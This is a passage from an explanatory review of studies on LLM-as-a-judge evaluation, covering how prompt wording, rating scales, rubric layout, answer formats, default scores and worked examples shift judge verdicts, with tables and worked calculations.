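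On the −3 to 3 scale, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral", although on this scale it is halfway between harmless and very toxic. A judge that gave 0 instead of −3 to one sentence in ten would raise its average by 0.3. Two other results fit this explanation. The longest prompt, which described each score level, removed most of the error. For sentiment, where the midpoint is neutral, the −3 to 3 scale was as accurate on average as the 1–7 scale.

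The two finer scales also gave slightly smaller errors on individual sentences, about 0.44 points compared with 0.51 on the 1–7 scale. Some of that gain probably comes from less rounding. The human score is an average of 10 or 15 ratings, so it can be a fraction such as 2.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match.

The choice of prompt and scale also affected which judge agreed most closely with people. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but ninth out of ten in two others. A researcher who compares judges with a single prompt may therefore pick a judge that would not rank first with a different prompt.

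### What the fall in leniency means

For the classification task, the same ten models checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, against the verified answers. Each model ran with three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 configurations in total. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Lowering the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

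Vaugrante and Hagendorff define *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. This does not mean that judges passed 29% fewer answers. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, and the reported leniency and error totals give these counts:

| | Shortest prompt | Middle prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
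| Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Total errors | 406 | 386 | 475 |
| Wrong answers passed | 330 | 283 | 249 |
| Right answers failed | 76 | 103 | 226 |
| Leniency | 81.3% | 73.3% | 52.4% |
| Error in the pass rate | +2.1 points | +1.5 points | +0.2 points |

The longest prompt lowered the pass rate by 1.9 points compared with the shortest. It produced the most errors but the most accurate pass rate, because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts as a default, which is reasonable for someone who needs accurate individual verdicts but less so for someone who needs an accurate pass rate.

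It is unclear which part of the longest prompt made the judges stricter, because it adds both worked examples (14, compared with four in the middle prompt and none in the shortest) and instructions. Some of those instructions change the standard by requiring the judge to check the reasoning behind a correct final answer and to fail the whole response for one critical error. A judge that fails a correct answer for faulty reasoning is following this prompt, but the study may count the verdict as an error.

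The problem is worse because the ground truth comes partly from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 configurations agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, and they settled the other 47 items by hand. Of the longest prompt's 226 wrong failures, 139 were on the 124 items where the configurations were nearly unanimous. If a few judges had spotted a real flaw in one of these items that the rest missed, their verdicts would have been counted as wrong. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, also account for about two thirds of the additional wrong failures, so the effect is much weaker for most of the others.

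The choice of model changed the pass rate more than the prompt did. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 214 errors in 3,600 verdicts, and in 208 of them it passed a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Terra made 158 errors and passed a wrong answer in 65 of them, so the two models' pass rates on the same answers differed by 6.4 percentage points.

### Rewording without adding anything

To measure how much wording alone matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared instructions that call for the same decision and the same labels. A longer prompt would also give the judge new information. For example, they compared "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with a prompt for a one-word answer on whether the statement is accurate. The study covers 880 items and 25 judges. It includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3, which now have successors, but no OpenAI models.

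Each judge evaluated each item four times, twice with each of two wordings. The researchers compared how often its verdict stayed the same after rewording with how often it stayed the same on an identical rerun. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence score for 99.8% of summaries on a rerun and for 79.2% after rewording, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average cost of rewording |
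|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The averages leave out judges whose reruns matched less than 90% of the time on a task. The researchers treated losses below 2 points as unimportant. They also corrected for related models not being independent evidence, since models from one company tend to share weaknesses. After this correction, the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points, while the evidence for the other two tasks was inconclusive.

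Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the number of possible scores. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the drop for coherence shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A five-point scale has four boundaries that a small change in the judge's assessment can cross, while a yes-or-no verdict has one. Most of the changed scores moved by one point. A researcher who only needs to know whether a summary is acceptable could avoid much of this instability by asking for fewer levels, but would lose detail.

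The coherence scores weren't very accurate. The best judge matched the experts' rounded average score on 45.2% of summaries, while always answering "4" would have matched it on 34.8%. It isn't surprising that the prompt's wording can change the score when a judge is so poor at choosing between neighbouring scores.

Subtracting rerun noise can also make an unstable judge look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 again through software for AI agents that sent items in batches of 50. Its coherence scores then matched on only 68.4% of identical reruns and 56.0% of reworded ones. The difference between these rates, used to measure the effect of rewording, fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the scores had become much less stable.

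The study assumes that its paired instructions are equivalent. Software checked that they requested the same labels and didn't reverse the question, but no independent person or model assessed whether they had the same meaning. Some pairs also put the material in different places in the prompt, so the effect isn't due to word choice alone.

### Rubric order and score labels

A rubric can keep every word of its descriptions and still affect the scores through its layout. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a rubric that listed scores from 1 to 5. They then reversed or shuffled the list, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of 2,780 responses whose score changed by any amount:

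| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Despite these flip rates, the changes did little harm to the judges' correlation with human scores. Reversing the rubric changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. The changed scores moved by about 1.15 points on average, so most moved to a neighbouring level. Such changes can affect an average over many responses much less than they affect a rule that rejects every response scored below 4.

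The experiment also didn't include identical reruns, so it can't separate the effect of the rubric from ordinary variation at temperature 0. The models had to write feedback before each score, which allows small differences to grow as the text gets longer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 27% of Qwen3-8B's coherence scores changed on an identical rerun at temperature 0, compared with 2.4% of Qwen3-32B's. Those figures can't simply be subtracted, because the tasks and prompts differ, but they suggest that a good part of Qwen3-8B's 46% is ordinary variation and that more of Qwen3-32B's 29% is a real effect of the rubric.

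Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as descending rubrics or letter grades, but the evidence is weak. A descending rubric raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores by about 0.02 on two datasets and lowered its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores by about 0.01 on two others. Letter grades helped DeepSeek-V3 but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. All five judge models have successors, so researchers would have to test the formats again on the model they use.

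### Free-form replies and default scores

The requested answer format can also matter. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans in which an AI model calls a series of software tools. Each judge gave a plan four separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, for its choice of tools, the inputs to them, the order of the steps and whether it covered the whole request. The researchers compared these scores with those of a program that knew the correct plan. Their measure, *alignment*, is 100% if the scores are identical and falls as the average difference between them grows.

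When Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B's plans, a prompt asking for a separate score on each aspect, in a fixed structure, gave alignment 4.8 to 6.5 points higher than a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B's plans, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The structured prompt also includes criteria for each aspect, so the gains may come from clearer criteria rather than the reply format. Tam and colleagues (2024), cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that strict output formats tended to hurt open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it.

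The default score, a small part of the prompt, had a more predictable effect. When the judges didn't see the correct plan, their instructions set the default to 1, or full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed it to 0.5, average alignment across six judges on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for plans from SmolLM3-3B and by 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by no more than 1 point for the three stronger models. Weak models make more mistakes, so a judge that starts from full marks gives them more undeserved credit. A high default can therefore make a weak model appear closer to a strong one than it is.

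### Why the studies disagree

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports the most striking result, though its experiment was the smallest. It tested two prompt templates on ten questions, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. For each question, each judge compared the same two answers 20 times with each template. The majority verdict changed between templates in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

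Even if the 20 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 25% would run from about 9% to 49%. The answers also had close average scores, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge that picks each of two answers half the time can easily favor different answers in two sets of 20 runs, even with the same template. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so wording wasn't the only difference. The experiment is good evidence that the winner of a close comparison can change on another attempt, but it provides little evidence about how often wording is the cause.

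A better way to compare studies is to look at models that appear in more than one. Five of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges also appear in the experiments by Bellibatlu and colleagues. This table shows the share of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Checking against a known answer, shortest and longest prompt | True or false, reworded | Coherence from 1 to 5, reworded | Coherence from 1 to 5, identical rerun |
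|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.1% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.9% | 9.6% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.0% | 20.8% | 24.0% | 3.2% |

When only two verdicts were possible, changing the prompt altered fewer than 10% of verdicts in both studies for four of the five judges. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B on the true-or-false task, where 11.4% of its replies were unreadable and 14.8% of its verdicts didn't match even on an identical rerun. All five judges changed their answers most often when rating a subjective quality on a five-point scale, although DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores changed almost as often on an identical rerun. Differences in the task therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between claims that judges are reliable and claims that they are unstable.

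Prompt changes also affect harder items more within a single study. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's classification task, changing the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts overall, but 17.5% on the 47 items where the judges disagreed most. Subjectivity has a similar effect in the study's rating tasks. Changing one setting moved the average rating by more than 0.2 points in 28% of comparisons for toxicity but only 3% for sentiment, and the human raters also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment.

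Stronger models tend to be less sensitive to rewording, but size does not reliably predict sensitivity. Llama 3 8B lost 33 points of agreement on coherence after rewording, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6. Yet among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest was the most sensitive on the relevance task. Researchers need to test the judge they plan to use on the kind of item they plan to grade, including borderline cases.

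### A shared judgment and separate output stages

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models to find out why their judgments differ between answer formats. In one example, Gemma 3 12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but they show how the same material can lead to different conclusions when the answer format changes.

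In the proposed explanation, the model's middle and later layers compute a judgment that doesn't depend on the answer format. Separate components near the end then convert that judgment into a token such as "3" or "No", and this conversion is fragile.

To find the components involved, Feldhus and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that should receive different ratings. They estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference in the *expected rating*, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

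expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

They repeated this for a 1–5 rating and for a yes-or-no question about the same material. The connections that appeared in both analyses were candidates for the shared judgment, and those that appeared in only one were candidates for a format-specific output stage. In one comparison on Gemma 3 12B, three of the 17 attention heads they examined were shared, nine served only the rating and five served only the classification. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.)

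The researchers then intervened in the models to check whether these components really mattered:

- They ran a prompt with a low-quality item and restored the selected connections to their values from the matching high-quality prompt. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all the difference in rating.
- They switched off the shared components. The models' judgments collapsed, but in four of the five models their performance on factual questions generally suffered less than when the researchers switched off an equal number of random components. In Gemma 3 12B it suffered more, so its judgment and factual knowledge seem to overlap.
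- They copied the shared components' activity from a prompt that produced a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would have produced a negative answer. If those components carry the judgment, the answer should become positive.

The last test is the most direct, and its results are mixed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the transfer changed at least 99% of answers on four of five tasks. The model wrote "Yes" or the equivalent label, never "5", so the output stage had converted the judgment into the new format. Across all five models, however, the transfer changed more than 90% of answers in only 6 of the 24 model-task pairs with results, and fewer than 10% in 11 of them.

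Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to output stages that don't accept the copied pattern, especially when there are three or more possible labels. They also found that changing activity along a single direction could shift ratings on tasks where copying the whole pattern failed. But they acknowledge that the shared components might themselves depend on the format in those cases. The evidence for two separate stages is strong for Qwen 2.5 7B and suggestive for the other models.

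All five are open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which all have successors. The experiments require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't repeat them on Claude, GPT or Gemini. The explanation also fits changes of answer format better than it fits paraphrases. Rewording the instructions changed the selected connections about as little as switching between two halves of the same dataset, although renaming labels in the prompt changed them noticeably.

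A small shift in probability can change the final score even when the underlying judgment barely moves. Suppose a judge gives a 10% probability to a score of 2, 50% to 3 and 40% to 4. Its most likely score is 3 and its expected rating is 3.3. If a new wording changes the probabilities of 3 and 4 to 44% and 46%, the most likely score becomes 4, but the expected rating rises only to 3.36. Researchers who can read a judge's token probabilities can therefore reduce this instability by using the expected rating. On 1–5 star ratings of Yelp reviews, Feldhus and colleagues found that the expected rating also worked better than the judgment signal they extracted from inside the model.

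## Worked examples in the prompt

A worked example shows the model a case with its answer, and it can convey several things at once. The three graded physics answers in the running example show that a verdict is a single word, either "correct" or "incorrect". They may also suggest that "correct" is more common, since two of the three have that grade. The answer "2" passes without a unit, which helps show where the boundary between the grades lies. A model that had never seen grading could also work out the task itself from the three cases. A teacher who adds examples usually wants to convey only the boundary, but the model receives the other information too.

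### Experiments from 2020 to 2022

Researchers call this effect *in-context learning*, because the model adapts to a task from the text in its context without changing its internal settings. Brown, Mann and colleagues made it widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020), using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as fitted into its context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones. The paper left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had already met in training.

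Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (February 2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that the order of the examples could matter as much as their content. They asked a smaller GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and put four labelled reviews in the prompt. Rearranging the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They identified three causes:

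- *Majority label bias* is a tendency to repeat the label that appears most often in the examples.
- *Recency bias* is a tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half were positive.
- *Common token bias* is a tendency to choose words that are frequent in the training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

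A year later, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, February 2022) tested whether the labels in the examples had to be right. It used six models, each with two ways of computing an answer, on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Performance fell more when the example texts came from an unrelated source (3 to 16 points in most of the setups) or when the labels were random English words (5 to 16 points with the standard way of computing answers). The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the models what the inputs and labels looked like.

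That would be a problem for the physics teacher, whose rule about units appears only in how answers are paired with grades. But the datasets covered familiar tasks such as sentiment analysis, which a model can do without learning the pairing from the prompt. None of the models in these three studies was a modern chat model, and all are long obsolete. Researchers can use the experiments to decide which effects to look for, but not to estimate how large those effects are today.

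### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction. They give the model the usual examples followed by an input with no content, such as "N/A", and measure the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

The next step is to divide the label probabilities for a real input by these figures and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If p is a label's probability for the real input and c is its probability for the empty one, then:

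calibrated probability of a label = (p / c) / (sum of p / c over all labels)

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive and 42% of being negative. Dividing gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, which rescale to 46% and 54%, so the label changes from positive to negative. With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

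Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. The correction helped most where the bias was large. With four examples, it raised the full-size GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%, but raised its accuracy on film reviews only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

The method is harder to apply to a judge. It requires the label probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also assumes that an empty input should get even odds, which is reasonable for a film review but not for a physics answer. A blank answer is wrong, so a good judge should give "incorrect" a high probability. Leaving the reference answer blank as well doesn't solve the problem, because the two blanks match. A researcher who has some human-graded answers can use them to choose the cut-off directly.

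### Newer models often do as well without examples

Current chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions, so they can usually answer in the right form without seeing an example. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (June 2025) found that recent models generally did no better on reasoning problems with eight worked examples in the prompt than with none, even when software picked the examples for each problem.

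Worked examples still help weaker models on some tasks. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (August 2025) tested reasoning from general statements that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised accuracy by 28.7% for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 25.1% for Claude 3 Haiku, but most strong models barely changed and Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8%. All these models now have successors. The pattern is roughly the reverse of what Brown and colleagues saw in 2020. A plausible explanation is that strong base models were better at using examples, whereas strong chat models already have most of what the examples would supply.

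Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (August 2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show what examples still change. They gave three models school mathematics problems with up to 16 worked solutions from the same dataset, each ending with four hash signs and the answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when software searched its reply for the hash signs, and when the researchers instead asked the model to state its final number:

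| Examples | Software searches for the hash signs | Model states its final number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The left-hand column mostly measures how often the model copied the format. More examples taught it the format but didn't improve its mathematics. With a written instruction about the format, the model needed fewer examples, scoring 83.3% with just one under the same search for the hash signs. Without any examples, it scored 88.6%. Pushkin and colleagues report a best result of 83.4% with dataset examples, but that figure covers only the runs scored by that search. The best result in the right-hand column is 87.6%, so using examples can lower the score by as little as one point.

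The loss was larger for Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It scored 83.8% without examples and at most 74.2% with solutions from the dataset. When the examples were its own correct solutions, it scored up to 83.6%. The harm therefore seems to come from making the model imitate an unfamiliar style. Dataset examples raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the least specialised of the three, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%, but adding only "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4%. All three models date from 2024 and have successors.

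Examples can also make models that reason before replying less accurate. *MedUPS* (August 2026) gave such models five medical cases with answers but no reasoning, and their accuracy fell, most of all for the models that reasoned longest without examples. According to the paper, the models probably imitated the short answers and reasoned less. In *Absurd World* (May 2026), which sets reasoning problems in altered versions of the real world, DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every problem correctly without examples but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the world's rules. Examples for a judge often contain only an answer and a verdict, so a researcher who adds them to a reasoning judge's prompt should check that its reasoning hasn't become shorter.

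### A small gain for small judges

Judging differs from solving school mathematics problems because the standard depends partly on who sets it. A strong model may solve physics problems perfectly but has not been told whether a particular teacher requires units, so examples could in principle help it grade answers even if it doesn't need them to solve the problems.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (September 2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared examples with other ways of improving a judge. Three small Qwen 3 models chose the better of two replies in RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories. They saw each pair in both orders. These are the averages across the four categories for the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters:

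| Judge prompt or setting | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1× |
| 3 examples | 82.2% | 3.7× |
| 7 examples | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Plain prompt with reasoning switched on | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Seven examples improved the judge about as much as a rubric but required over six times as much computation. The first three provided most of the gain. Seven examples raised accuracy by 9 points on difficult chat comparisons, 7.5 on safety and only 2 on reasoning, and lowered it by almost a point on ordinary chat. On safety, where a correct verdict depends on a policy that someone can write down, the rubric did better than either the examples or having the judge reason. These models are very small by current standards, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

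The evidence from specialist work is weaker. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (January 2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal had a legal expert read passages from European Court of Human Rights cases and judge whether they supported the finding that someone's rights had been violated, and whether they were sufficient to establish it. The expert assessed 30 documents, three sets of passages from each of ten cases. Three models made the same judgments, first without examples and then with the expert's assessments of four other documents.

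The examples had no consistent effect. On sufficiency, Gemma 2 27B's kappa with the expert rose from −0.03 to 0.20, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.40 to 0.30 and Mixtral 8x7B's barely changed. On support, agreement rose for Gemma and Mixtral and again fell for Llama. With 30 documents, the 95% interval for Llama's 0.30 is 0.00 to 0.60, so even the direction of these changes is uncertain. All three models are at least two years old.

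### Detecting more faults or flagging more answers

A worked example can help a judge tell good answers from bad, or it can just make the judge stricter or more lenient. A stricter judge catches more faults but also flags more good answers, so a researcher who counts only the faults caught can mistake strictness for better judgment.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, October 2026) gives enough detail to separate them. The researchers put 1,124 questions to four chatbots, and experts labelled whether each reply was consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four models then judged the 3,356 replies that the experts had called clearly aligned or misaligned. The first prompt gave only a brief instruction, and the second added the Declaration's main principles. The third kept those principles and added four examples, with one clear and one borderline case each of alignment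 and misalignment. The judges had to answer without writing any reasoning.

Adding the principles changed accuracy by less than 1 point for the three stronger judges, and adding the examples changed it by at most 1.3 points. The fourth judge, Qatar's Fanar model, changed much more. With the examples, it detected 45% of misaligned replies, up from 26%.

A standard measure from the study of perception, called *d′* ("d-prime"), can test this. It treats a judge as giving each reply a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. If the scores of good and bad replies form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes how many replies of each kind the judge flags, but it doesn't change d′. The formula is:

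d′ = z(share of bad replies flagged) − z(share of good replies flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Without examples, Fanar flagged 25.7% of bad replies and 0.9% of good ones, which gives −0.65 − (−2.37) = 1.72. With examples it flagged 45.2% and 2.7%, which gives −0.12 − (−1.93) = 1.81. The published counts give these values for the four judges, with the detailed prompt before the arrow and the four-example prompt after it:

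| Judge | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.49 → 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.28 → 2.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.30 → 2.28 |
| Fanar C-2 27B | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.72 → 1.81 |

Almost all of Fanar's apparent improvement came from a lower threshold for flagging violations. Its d′ also rose, but the rise could easily be chance because Fanar flagged only 16 good replies without examples. Only Gemini shows some sign of better detection. These results support Raad and colleagues' conclusion that the examples mainly adjusted how strict the judges were. The lower threshold was still useful for Fanar, which had been missing three quarters of the violations, and its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.6%. Fanar's safety filter refused about a third of the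 items, so its figures describe a different and probably easier sample.

The change is clearest on 711 further replies that the experts had labelled partially aligned, which the judges had to call either aligned or misaligned. Examples lowered the share that Fanar called aligned from 90.8% to 76.1% and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 37.7% to about 41%. The judges' shares moved closer together but stayed in the same order, and the differences between them were still larger than any change the examples made. Raad and colleagues used only one set of four examples, so another set might have moved the thresholds differently. Newer versions of at least three of these judges are available.

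### When most of the examples pass

UDHRBench used equal numbers of each label. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, November 2026) tested unequal numbers. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The researchers kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. Two people graded the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

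| Labels of the four examples | NExT-QA answers accepted | MSVD-QA answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of the four examples in its prompt were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. A company that used mostly good answers as examples in its grading prompt could therefore report a much higher score without improving its model.

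Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an unequal mix of accepted and rejected examples can raise scores but not lower them, because using three rejected examples did not produce a corresponding drop. They suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so accepted examples reinforced this tendency while rejected ones had to overcome it. The evidence for both claims is weak. When the examples were evenly split, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases, which shows no obvious tendency to accept. Each unequal mix was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with three accepted answers had a different mix of question types. A different set with three rejected answers might lower the acceptance rate.

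With the first balanced set of examples, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA came within 1 point of people's, but only because 40 wrong acceptances and 42 wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. The judge gave 82 wrong verdicts out of 200, compared with 73 with the mostly accepting set.

A single example is riskier than four. In a larger run with one example, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five different examples. With four examples, it ranged from 53.6% to 57.9% across the four sets that did not lean towards acceptance. The answering model saw the same examples in these runs, so some of the variation may come from its answers rather than the judge.

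### One example on a five-point scale

Li and colleagues began studying scoring bias after noticing a similar problem in a judge for a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of other, unrelated answers changed. They give no figures for the change. Two mechanisms are likely. The judge may repeat the number in the example, which would produce more 4s. Or it may score other answers relative to the example. In that case, if the example is better than what the judge would normally score as a 4, answers of ordinary quality will get lower scores.

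Their main experiment tested something close to the second mechanism. Adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 points changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset. Some changes may have been corrections, because a reference answer also shows the judge what a good reply contains. A researcher who adds an example for one score level should therefore expect scores to change across the whole scale, and can't compare the new scores with old ones.

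### Dozens or hundreds of examples

*Many-shot* prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of examples, should reduce the influence of any single one. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (June 2024), Song, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of the scores changed when they repeated the grading. As they added examples, repeated scores agreed more often, but the improvement had stopped by 256. Adding questions and answers without scores made almost no difference.

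This shows that many examples can make a judge more consistent, but not that they make it more accurate. GPT-4o produced the example scores and also decided whether the new evaluations were better than the old ones. The problems have known answers, but the paper doesn't report whether the examples made the scores match correctness more closely. A judge that learned to give the most common score in its examples would also become more consistent. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and testing the accuracy of a current judge would require human grades or an answer key.

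### Three sets of examples for the ball question

The following invented figures show the difference between moving a threshold and teaching a rule. They use the same 100 answers as before, of which 60 are correct. Without the rubric, the judge wrongly fails 25 of those 60 for leaving out the unit.

Suppose the teacher first adds three examples of complete, well-written answers, all graded "correct". These examples contain no information about units, but they make the judge more likely to grade any doubtful answer "correct". The judge might then pass 10 of the 25 answers without units and 10 wrong answers that sound plausible.

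The teacher then switches to a balanced set of two obviously right answers and two obviously wrong ones. This removes the push towards "correct", but the judge could already grade answers that obvious, so its verdicts return to what they were before.

The last set has four answers near the boundary, all about a ball at the top of its flight. "9.8, downwards" and "10, towards the ground" are labelled "correct". "9.8 m/s²" and "9.8 m/s², upwards" are labelled "incorrect", the first because it gives no direction. The examples show that an answer needs a direction but not a unit. A judge that infers this rule should recover most of the 25 answers without accepting many wrong ones.

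| Examples | Right answers passed (of 60) | Wrong answers passed (of 40) | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0 | 35% | 75% |
| Three, all "correct" | 45 | 10 | 55% | 75% |
| Four clear cases, balanced | 35 | 0 | 35% | 75% |
| Four boundary cases, balanced | 57 | 1 | 58% | 96% |

The first set brings the pass rate close to the true 60% without making the judge more accurate. Only the boundary set improves the verdicts, because only it contains information the judge lacked. The teacher could instead have written "a missing unit does not matter, but the direction does", which is shorter than the examples and less likely to have side effects. Examples are most useful when a standard is hard to put into words, such as how much originality an essay needs for a top grade.

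### Choosing and checking examples

Examples generally calibrate a judge when they settle cases that the instructions leave open and the judge applies the same distinction to new answers. If they only repeat distinctions the judge already makes, they probably mainly shift its threshold. That can still help when the judge's errors are mostly in one direction, as Fanar's were, but the researcher has to know the direction first. Researchers can check which effect the examples had by having the judge grade the same human-labelled answers with and without them. Its judgment has improved if it passes more right answers and no more wrong ones, but if it passes more of both, its threshold has probably moved.

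*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) describes a way to choose examples for a rating scale. The researchers had 97 stories with human ratings from 1 to 5. They set aside 20% as possible examples, used software to group these by rating, and took representative stories from each group so that the prompt covered the range of scores, not just good stories. They used the other 80% to compare the judge with human raters before relying on it. The two sets must be kept separate because a judge can match the ratings of stories in its own prompt by copying them.

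Ahmad and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with at least four different sets of examples and reporting the average and the spread. This also helps when comparing two models. If one model leads with every set, the choice of examples probably isn't the reason. If the lead changes from one set to another, the researcher can't tell which model is better.

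## Instructions and evidence spread over several turns

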